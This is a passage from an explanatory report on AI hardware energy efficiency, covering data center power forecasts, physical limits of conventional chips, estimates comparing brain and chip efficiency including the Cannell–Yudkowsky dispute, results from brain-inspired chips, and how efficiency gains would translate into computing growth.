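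The efficiency of whole sites improved about as much as that of the chips. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's 8-bit speed at about 3.5 times that of the GB200. Liu's figures for Vera Rubin imply 280 kilowatts of site power per rack, compared with 170 in Rasgon's estimate for the GB200. With 3.5 times the computing for 1.65 times the power, the newer site does about 2.1 times as much computing per joule. Nvidia is more optimistic and lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kilowatts of site power per chip. Liu's figures imply 3.9 kilowatts, so Nvidia's design presumably relies on software to keep the chips from all drawing their maximum power at once.

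Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin as for the GB200. That figure is the best case for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and reflects faster memory and links between chips as well as improved arithmetic. Nvidia earlier claimed a 25-fold gain for the B200 over the H100 on some serving work, although the rated efficiency had risen by only about 60%.

Even so, serving AI models has improved faster than chips' rated speeds suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

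### Where the gains came from

Arithmetic uses a surprisingly small part of a chip's energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected these approximate figures, given here in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 |
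| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, the same energy as 500 arithmetic operations on it. An H100 running at its rated speed uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, so only about a fifth of its energy goes to arithmetic. It can reach that speed only by using each number it reads hundreds of times. Chip designers have therefore put more memory on the processor to reduce the energy used by memory reads. High-bandwidth memory and batching also reduce this energy.

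Specialized circuits save energy by doing more operations per instruction. An ordinary processor handles an instruction for every few operations. The tensor cores that Nvidia introduced with the V100 multiply whole blocks of numbers for each instruction, so the energy used to handle it is spread over many operations. Much overhead remains. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. If a third of the H100's transistors are there for 16-bit work, the chip has about ten times that many of them for each operation it completes in a clock cycle. More specialized designs can be more efficient. In 2024, Meta's own AI chip did up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit FLOP per joule, 50% more than the H100.

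Lower precision makes chips more efficient because a multiplier has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size. In practice, this only about doubles a chip's speed, partly because the amount of data to move falls only by half. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

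Smaller transistors save energy because they need less charge to switch and the wires between them are shorter, but they account for only part of the improvement in AI chips. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips has grown about 60% a year since 2015, but attributes only about 20% a year to more operations per second in the same number format. Tensor cores and lower precision added the rest. These figures measure speed rather than efficiency, and power per chip also rose, but they suggest that over half of the progress came from changes that designers can make only once or a few times.

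### The forecast for the largest training runs

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast how much power the largest training runs would need. A run needs less power if the chips are more efficient or if it spreads the work over more days:

growth in power = growth in computation / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

They assumed that each year the computation in the largest runs would continue to grow 4.2-fold, efficiency would improve by 33–52%, and runs would become 10–20% longer. The lower efficiency figure is the average of the 26% and 40% estimates. The higher one adds a single doubling from the switch to 8-bit training, spread over five years. Using the middle of each range, power would grow by a factor of 4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6, a year.

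The largest AI training runs of early 2025 used 100–150 MW. The forecast was that the largest runs would use 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The 2030 range matches growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year from about 80 MW, the trend line's value at the beginning of 2025.

By that arithmetic, the largest run at the end of 2026 would need about 400–700 MW. The biggest sites already have well over this capacity. New Carlisle's IT capacity corresponds to about 1.2 GW with cooling and losses included. But a company can divide a site among many jobs, and training runs seem to have grown more slowly than forecast. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so growth of 4.2 times a year would have brought the largest run to about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by late 2026. Ostrovsky's July 2026 figure for a recent leading model was only about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. H100s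 running at 35% of their rated speed could do that much computation in 100 days with around 50 MW.

The new sites have probably been used mostly for experiments and for running models for users, which already took far more computing than final training runs did. Ostrovsky was giving a round number for a typical leading model, and someone may have trained a much larger one without disclosing it, but a fiftyfold gap is hard to explain that way.

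EPRI's forecast of power capacity for all AI data centers looks too low so far. EPRI assumed 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and growth of 60–70% a year in most of its scenarios, which would give less than 30 GW by the end of 2026. The likely figure is 40–60 GW. Part of the difference comes from the 2025 starting figure, since estimates of AI's power capacity that year varied widely depending on what they included.

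### Landauer's bound and the energy in wires

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit that might be 0 or 1 reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers the entropy of the memory cell by *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the cell must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the bound is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, which leaves out the factor ln 2, but the difference is far too small to affect their conclusions.

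The bound applies to arithmetic because ordinary logic circuits routinely discard information. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 outputs 0 for the other three pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0.

For each 16-bit operation, an H100 uses enough energy to erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum. No practical chip could operate at this minimum, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. Ho and colleagues assume that a reliable transistor needs 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules each time it switches, roughly 10 to 350 times the minimum.

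Wires are the larger expense. To send a 1, a chip charges a wire to its operating voltage, and to send a 0 it drains the wire again. Each cycle of charging and draining turns this much energy into heat:

E = *C* × *V*<sup>2</sup>

*V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the charge the wire stores per volt. Wires on current chips have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, and Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about 240 nanometers of wire for each transistor. At 0.7 volts, one cycle on that much wire uses 2.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules, about 8,000 times Landauer's bound.

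The capacitance per centimeter of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, so to save energy designers have to shorten the wires or lower the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut the energy to a quarter, but transistors at low voltage switch slowly and leak current even when they are off. The difficulty of lowering the voltage is a large part of why progress has slowed. Computers' energy efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years between 1950 and 2000, when voltages could fall as transistors shrank. Since then it has doubled about every 2.6 years, according to EPRI.

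### How much room conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues estimated the highest efficiency that conventional chips could reach by adding the energy for transistors to the energy for wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage<sup>2</sup>)

They considered 4-bit arithmetic, which uses the least energy, and gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Drawing random values from these ranges many times gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit FLOP per joule. Since a 16-bit multiplier is about 16 times as large as a 4-bit one, the equivalent at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

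Rubin is still far below the limit. At 16 bits, the limit is 130 to 170 times Rubin's efficiency. At 4 bits, where Rubin does 15 to 19 trillion FLOP per joule, the limit is 240 to 310 times as high. The second range is higher because real chips gain less from lower precision than the size of the multiplier implies. If efficiency grows 40% a year, a 130-fold improvement would take 14 years, and at 30% a year, a 310-fold improvement would take 22. Chips would then reach the limit in the 2040s, though progress would probably slow well before that.

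The estimate is optimistic because it counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and not the much longer path to memory. Shrinking transistors will also help less than before. An industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that the spacing between transistors will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037.

The limit applies only to conventional chips. The calculation leaves out analog chips, optical links, designs that compute inside the memory, and circuits that recover the charge from their wires instead of turning it into heat. The human brain isn't a conventional chip, so its efficiency could be above or below the limit.

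No later calculation of the same kind seems to have replaced this one, and EPRI still relied on it in 2025. S&P Global reports a much higher target from Applied Materials, which sells chipmaking equipment and so has a commercial interest in forecasts of better chips. The company set a goal in 2018 of improving performance per watt 1,000-fold, and has since raised it to 10,000-fold by 2040. A 10,000-fold improvement on the V100, the leading chip of 2018, would be about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit FLOP per joule, 14 times Ho and colleagues' central limit. The target must therefore include gains from lower precision or software, or assume chips that work differently from today's.

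Savings outside the chip are also limited. Large training runs typically reach only 30–40% of their chips' rated speed, so perfect software could at most about triple the useful work. Eliminating the power used by the rest of the server would also halve power use, which EPRI equates to two or three years of normal progress in chips.

### Why better chips haven't reduced electricity use

More efficient chips lower AI's electricity use only if the amount of computing grows more slowly than efficiency, and so far computing has grown much faster. If computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 in a year and efficiency improves by 40%, power use still grows by a factor of 1.9.

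S&P Global goes further and argues that efficiency itself increases the total. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power led people to use many more engines. A similar effect, called rebound, offsets at least part of the savings from many kinds of efficient machines.

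For AI, the original form of the argument is weak, because even halving the chips' power use lowers the yearly cost of a new site by only 10–12%. Customers would have to buy twice as much computing in response to a price cut of about 11% for that saving alone to keep electricity use from falling, and few products have customers that sensitive to price.

Two other factors explain the growth better. Computing per dollar has improved about as much as computing per watt with each new generation of chips, so a company that spends the same amount on newer chips gets more computing but needs about as much power as before. Companies have also been spending far more each year. Epoch AI describes the power needed per dollar of chips as roughly flat. This has been true over the long run, but Foxconn's figures for Vera Rubin suggest that it has recently fallen.

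The other mechanism is the shortage of power. An owner short of power will use its whole grid connection however efficient its chips are, so the rebound is complete. EPRI warned that a breakthrough in efficiency could therefore speed up the growth of computing instead of slowing the growth of power demand.

The evidence from AI is consistent with a strong rebound but doesn't measure it. Google cut the energy for a text prompt to its Gemini models 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and S&P Global presents this as an example of the Jevons paradox. But the total electricity used for those prompts rose only if people's use of Gemini grew more than 33-fold, which S&P Global doesn't show. After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the usual computing, every large American cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI spending for 2025, but many of those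 increases might have happened anyway.

S&P Global expects efficiency to avoid perhaps "tens of percent" of the new capacity that AI would otherwise need. The largest site of November 2026 would need more than twice as much power to do the same computing if its chips were only as efficient as those of August 2024. But its owner would probably have built a smaller site in that case, so only part of the difference counts as electricity saved.

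## What brain-level efficiency means for a chip

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so the brain's FLOP per joule can't be looked up like a chip's. Instead, researchers usually estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do everything a brain does, then divide by the brain's 20 watts. Plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, so the efficiency gap between brains and chips is uncertain by the same factor.

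### How many FLOP/s would match a brain

The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

The method Carlsmith takes most seriously models the brain's mechanisms. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. On average, each one receives a spike somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse:

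low estimate: 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s

high estimate: 10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

Another approach starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight, since nobody fully knows what the visual cortex does and the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. Physics also sets a rough ceiling, because Landauer's bound allows at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures a second on 20 watts at body temperature. The remaining method infers computing power from how much information moves around the brain, but Carlsmith hadn't vetted those estimates.

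Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do a brain's work, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. These figures estimate how much computing would be enough, which is easier to argue for than how much is necessary. If better software could do the same work with less, the brain's useful computation per joule is lower than the figures suggest. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have favoured low numbers.

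Energy estimates are far higher for machines that copy more of the biology. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, cite a calculation, based on a Swiss project to simulate a mouse brain, that imitating a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. But a machine could probably think without reproducing every detail of a living cell.

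Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. They simulated groups of neurons arranged on a sphere and calculated how much information the firing patterns could hold and process. This differs from the amount of arithmetic a computer would need to do the same tasks, so Carlsmith's range seems better to use here.

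### A chip beside the brain

At 20 watts, Carlsmith's range is 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per joule, with 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> in the middle. Nvidia's Rubin, the newest chip in the earlier comparison, does about 8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule at 8 bits, using the midpoint of its range.

Chips fall short of their rated efficiency in a working data center. GPUs use about half of a site's electricity over a year, and large training runs reach 30–40% of the chips' rated speed. Multiplying the rated 8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule by 0.5 and 0.35 leaves 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> useful FLOP per joule.

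| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | Rubin at its rated speed | Rubin training a model in a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | Chip 17 times ahead | Chip 3 times ahead |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | Brain 6 times ahead | Brain 33 times ahead |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Brain 580 times ahead | Brain 3,300 times ahead |

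The best chips may already be more efficient than a brain, or they may be thousands of times less efficient. On the middle estimate, if efficiency improved by 30% a year, the chip alone would match the brain in about seven years and the whole site would match it in about 13.

Chips compare less well with the brain when they serve users. Nishball and colleagues reported tests in which one Nvidia B300 running DeepSeek R1 handled about 8,000 tokens a second with good software. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the chip did roughly 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP/s. At 2.8 kilowatts of site power per chip, that is 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per joule, which is below the lowest figure for the brain and about 1/240 of the middle one.

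Comparing a brain with a whole site somewhat favors the brain, though. The site's power use includes cooling and power supplies, but the brain's 20 watts exclude the heart and lungs that keep it running. A resting human body uses about 100 watts, so counting all of it would cut the brain's efficiency advantage by a factor of five.

FLOP counts also leave out memory, which Carlsmith considers just as important. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every synapse. The computer didn't have that much memory, so the program recalculated the brain's wiring at every time step.

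Even with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and 5 bits each, a copy of the brain's connections would take about 60 terabytes. That would fill the memory of more than 200 Rubin chips, which together draw at least 400 kilowatts. Those chips could do the arithmetic for thousands of brains at the middle estimate, but they would come close to their rated efficiency only by running thousands of copies at once, for the same reason that companies batch requests from many users.

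Comparing the energy that a brain and a machine use to finish the same task avoids counting FLOP, and on some tasks the machine already uses less. The 0.6 watt-hours that Ostrovsky estimates for a short chatbot message would run a brain for less than two minutes. A person typing 40 words a minute would write about 70 words in that time, and chatbots often write several hundred.

The brain is far more energy-efficient at learning. Running at 20 watts, it uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that draws 50 MW for 100 days uses 120,000 megawatt-hours, about 34,000 times as much. But the trained model can then serve millions of people, while each person has to learn separately.

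### Why the brain uses so little energy

In brains, as in chips, moving information takes much more energy than computing with it. Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses about 0.1 watts for computing and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The brain saves energy largely by sending few signals and using little energy to send each one.

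Neurons can fire quickly but seldom do. Chiel and colleagues describe the neurons involved in learning, memory and decisions as mostly silent. Each of these neurons receives inputs from about 10,000 others, a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion. A GPU usually multiplies whole blocks of numbers, even when many are zero. Doubling the number of neurons in a fully connected artificial network quadruples the number of connections and roughly quadruples the energy, whereas doubling the neurons in a brain only about doubles the energy.

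The brain's signals are also slow. A neuron can fire up to about a thousand times a second, while a chip's transistors can switch more than a billion times. Slow signals can use a lower voltage, around a tenth of a volt in a neuron compared with about 0.7 volts in a chip. Since the energy to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, that difference alone would let a signal on the same wire use about 50 times less energy.

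A synapse stores its own strength, so the brain avoids the memory reads that use so much of a chip's energy. The brain's arithmetic is also imprecise. A synapse multiplies a signal by letting through more or fewer ions (charged atoms), whereas a digital multiplier needs thousands of transistors. The number of ions varies at random by roughly the square root of the total. With 10,000 ions, the variation is about 100, or 1%, which gives six or seven bits of precision. Each further bit takes four times as many ions, so analog arithmetic saves energy only when low precision is enough.

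### The dispute over the brain's physical limits

If the brain is far from the limits of physics, future computers could be far more efficient than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, disputed that figure in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). The question matters to both because it affects how much an AI could gain by redesigning its own hardware.

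Cannell's view is that the brain is close to the best practical computer that runs on 10 watts, the figure he uses for the brain's power. Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, offered money to anyone who could examine the argument in depth, and the announcement includes Cannell's own summary. It runs roughly as follows:

- The parts of a computer can't get much smaller than a few nanometers.
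- Each part must spend several times Landauer's bound to work reliably at speed.
- A wire is a row of such parts, each of which copies a bit to the next, so sending a bit has a minimum cost per nanometer.
- Parts that avoid this cost, such as optical links, are too large or too slow to replace most of the wiring.

By this reasoning, the brain's wiring needs about a watt if, as Cannell assumes, it is about a million kilometers long and carries around 10 bits a second. The synapses need up to another watt, so a 10-watt brain could be using only about ten times the minimum power.

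One critic in the discussion doubted that such a wasteful process could be near any limit. Each spike releases about 10,000 molecules at a synapse, and the cells then have to pump those molecules and thousands of ions back. Cannell replied that a synapse does more than pass on a single bit. It stores a strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it during learning, and a precise analog multiplication takes many particles. This explains why one molecule wouldn't be enough, but it doesn't show that a different device would need as much energy.

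The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil argued that point in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Cannell had estimated that an analog multiplication at 8-bit precision takes about 6,000 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules). But physics doesn't require the multiplication to be analog. A digital one has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts at Landauer's bound, nearly 20,000 times less.

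Cannell answered that he had only meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of every signal into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Reversible computers, which would recover most of that energy, might be much more efficient, but Cannell doubts they will ever be practical at room temperature.

Measurements of living brains support Yudkowsky on the thermodynamic limit. Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computation takes about 10<sup>8</sup> times the lowest possible energy. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study of blowflies in which sending one bit of visual information took about 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, or 17 million times Landauer's bound. Ma and Guo disagree and put the brain's power for computing and communication at only 1.26 times the bound. Their result depends on the very high FLOP/s figure from their model, so it is much weaker evidence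 than an audit of the energy cells use.

### Does a wire have a minimum cost?

Cannell's case depends most on the claim that sending a bit one millimeter along a wire takes at least about 10 femtojoules (10<sup>−14</sup> joules). Real chips use 10–100 femtojoules. That range fits the theory, but ordinary electronics also explains it, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023) starts from the usual formula, in which energy grows with the square of the voltage. Chips use about 500 millivolts because a normal transistor needs that much to switch reliably. The wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts, so chips use a voltage about 700 times higher than the wire needs, and about 500,000 times as much energy. The formula does not prevent engineers from lowering the voltage.

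Byrnes also argues against treating a wire as a row of separate parts. If the voltage at one end of a wire 0.1 millimeters long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises almost simultaneously. No part of the wire holds an old bit that the next bit has to erase, so Landauer's bound doesn't apply along its length.

A contestant called spxtr tested the claim on a real product, following a suggestion by Ege Erdil, one of Ho's co-authors on the limits of conventional chips. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation:

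- One watt of signal enters a coaxial cable 100 meters long, and 0.094 watts come out, so the cable turns 0.906 watts into heat.
- With the ordinary thermal noise of a warm cable, the signal that comes out can carry up to 160 billion bits a second.
- Dividing the heat by the bits and by 100,000 millimeters gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter.

This is well over 100 times below Cannell's minimum, and adding much more noise hardly changes it. The example shows that his minimum is not a true physical limit, because a commercially available cable falls below it. It provides little evidence about what chipmakers can build, because the cable is far too thick to fit on a chip. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more skeptical of them afterward.

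Using the lower voltage would require a different kind of switch, or billions of tiny converters to raise the voltage again at each transistor. Byrnes lists several candidates, including switches that physically move to touch a contact. Some have worked in laboratories, but Byrnes doesn't expect chipmakers to adopt them soon.

Cannell's narrower claim, about conventional computers, holds up better. Ho and colleagues' central limit for conventional chips is 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per joule at 16 bits and 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> at 4 bits. On the middle estimate, the 16-bit limit is 6 times the brain's efficiency and the 4-bit limit is about 90 times. If matching a brain takes 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the brain is at the 4-bit limit. Conventional chips could therefore probably become more efficient than the brain, but by far less than a factor of a million.

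### What brain-inspired and analog chips have measured

Chip designers have copied several of the brain's methods. IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip that keeps a model's parameters beside the circuits that use them. IBM has also built an analog chip that stores each parameter as the electrical resistance of a small piece of material. The chip multiplies by sending a current through the material, so it never has to fetch the parameter. Intel's Loihi 2 communicates in spikes and uses little energy when nothing changes.

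The main published results come from the companies' own researchers and their collaborators. Modha and colleagues (2023) tested NorthPole on images in *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, and IBM researchers tested it with a language model in 2024. Ambrogio and colleagues (2023) described the analog chip in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*. Abreu and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on Loihi 2 in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*.

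| Chip | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | Classifying images | A GPU from a similar manufacturing process | 25 times as many images per joule |
| NorthPole, 16 chips | Running a language model with 3 billion parameters | The GPU with the fastest responses | 73 times as many tokens per joule |
| IBM's analog chip | Recognizing speech | – | Up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule |
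| Loihi 2 | Running a language model with 370 million parameters | Ordinary language models on a small GPU for portable devices | About half the energy |

Most of NorthPole's 73-fold advantage seems to depend on wanting very quick answers. A GPU responds fastest when it serves few users at once, which is also when it wastes the most energy. The 16 NorthPole chips produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per joule at two FLOP per parameter. The B300 that ran DeepSeek R1 for many users did about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup>, counting only the chip's own power. The comparison is loose because most of the B300's tokens were input, which takes less energy to process, and NorthPole uses a much older manufacturing process.

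IBM's analog chip, also made with an older process, did more operations per joule than Rubin is rated for at 8 bits. But running a speech model of about 45 million parameters took five of these chips. Each NorthPole chip has 224 megabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would fill more than 2,000 of them. None of these results comes close to the middle estimate for the brain, 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, and none involved training a large model.

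Projected efficiencies for unbuilt hardware are much higher. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) projected that a machine that computes with light would perform 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule. That is over 100 times the efficiency of a leading GPU and ten times the middle estimate for the brain. Their prototype could only do small tasks, such as classifying tiny pictures of digits and clothes.

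Extropic, a start-up whose circuits use random electrical noise to compute, announced in 2025 that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The company based that figure on a model of a chip it hadn't yet built, and the images were again tiny pictures of clothes. In early 2026, Chiel and colleagues still wrote that brain-inspired hardware "may lead to significant savings".

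## What brain-level efficiency would change

Suppose a chipmaker learns from the brain how to save energy, and sells a chip that does the same work as today's with a tenth of the electricity, or even a thirty-third. The lower figure would close the gap on Carlsmith's middle estimate, by which a data center training a model uses about 33 times as much energy per operation as a brain. Assume also that the memory, network and other equipment improve as much as the chip, and that the price per FLOP/s stays the same. The amount of extra computing the world would get depends on whether money, power or chips are scarce.

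The gain depends heavily on the assumption about the other equipment. GPUs use only about 57% of the power that an AI site's computing equipment draws at its peak. If GPUs became ten times as efficient and the rest of that equipment became no more efficient, the site could do about twice as much computing with the same power. Even if the GPUs used no electricity, it could do only 2.3 times as much.

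### If money is scarce

A buyer with a fixed budget gains only as much computing as the savings can buy. If *s* is the share of yearly cost that falls in line with power use, and the new equipment is *k* times as efficient, then

gain in computing per dollar = 1 / (1 − *s* × (1 − 1/*k*))

In Epoch AI's model of a gigawatt site, electricity is 7% of the yearly cost, so the gain can't exceed 1/0.93, or about 1.08. An owner who builds a new site for the efficient chips can also install less power and cooling equipment, which accounts for another 13–17% of the cost and raises *s* to 20–24%.

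| Efficiency compared with today | Gain from electricity alone | Gain including power and cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.04 | 1.11–1.14 |
| 10 times | 1.07 | 1.22–1.28 |
| 33 times | 1.07 | 1.24–1.30 |
| No electricity used | 1.08 | 1.25–1.32 |

The first doubling of efficiency brings nearly half of the total possible gain, and going from 10 times to 33 times adds about 2%. Location matters more than that last increase. At the Irish electricity price of about 30 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the limit would be about 1.27 in an existing building and 1.5 in a new one. For the average US site, the limit would be only 1.39 even if the whole building, the substation and the electricity cost nothing.

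### If power is scarce

When power is the limit, computing rises in proportion to efficiency until something else runs out. The company in the earlier example has 0.5 GW of power and enough chips to use 0.73 GW. If its chips used half as much power, it could switch all of them on and do 1.46 times as much computing. If they used a tenth as much, the gain would be the same, because the company would have no more chips to switch on.

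The industry as a whole doesn't have many spare chips either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were working if chips take three months to go into service, and about 12 million if they take six. Switching on the rest would have multiplied the world's AI computing by 1.25 to 1.7. The gain from removing the power shortage would have been smaller, since part of the delay is ordinary installation work. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave said its installations took about three months.

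Going further would take many more chips. Filling one gigawatt would take about 5.5 million chips that are ten times as efficient, and the servers and network equipment would cost $240 billion at today's price per FLOP/s. That is a third of what Wall Street expected all the big companies to spend on AI in 2026.

Making all AI equipment ten times as efficient wouldn't bring ten times the computing any time soon. It would mostly keep power from being a problem for a few years. AI's power needs have roughly doubled each year. At that rate, power use would return to today's level in 3.3 years after a tenfold gain and in five after a 33-fold gain. In the meantime, chip production would determine how fast computing grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

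### If chips are scarce

If factories already make as many chips as they can, and each chip does the same number of operations, lower power use adds almost no computing. One small exception is that designers limit a chip's speed partly to keep it cool, so a chip that gives off less heat could run somewhat faster.

If equipment were ten times as efficient, a new gigawatt site's worth of computing would cost $1.5–1.8 billion a year less in electricity, power equipment and cooling. Buyers competing for the same chips could then pay over a quarter more for the hardware and be no worse off, so much of the savings would probably go to Nvidia and the memory makers.

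### Converting the gains into time

AI companies add computing so quickly that they would soon have reached the same level without the new chip. The time it saves is

years saved = ln(gain) / ln(growth per year)

The growth rate depends on what one counts. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six, but there is little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025. OpenAI's total computing, which is better documented, grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026.

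| Gain in computing | Growth of 5 times a year | 4 times a year | 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (money scarce, existing building) | 17 days | 20 days | 29 days |
| 1.3 (money scarce, new building) | 2 months | 2.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 (power scarce, unlimited chips and money) | 17 months | 20 months | 29 months |
| 33 (power scarce, unlimited chips and money) | 26 months | 30 months | 44 months |

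Spending figures suggest a growth rate close to those in the first two columns. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that spending on computing grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. AI chips do 49% more per dollar each year, so if rents fell as fast as chips improved, the two companies' computing would grow 4.5-fold and sixfold a year, respectively. Rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, so the rates for that year are probably lower. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a 1.08-fold gain equals 19 days of growth, and a tenfold gain equals about a year and a half.

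The table assumes that everyone gets the better equipment at once, but in practice owners would add the new chips to the ones they have. When the world's computing grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips less than a year old do about 60% of it. The new design could therefore do most of the world's AI computing within a year if it replaced everything else on sale.

It also assumes that growth continues at the same rate afterwards. If growth slows, the same efficiency gain equals more months of growth. One reason to expect a slowdown is that some of the growth has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the leading developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth becomes 3.6-fold, and a tenfold efficiency gain equals 22 months of growth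 instead of 17.

### Algorithms against computing

AI progress comes not only from more computing but also from better training methods and data, which let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all others, with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

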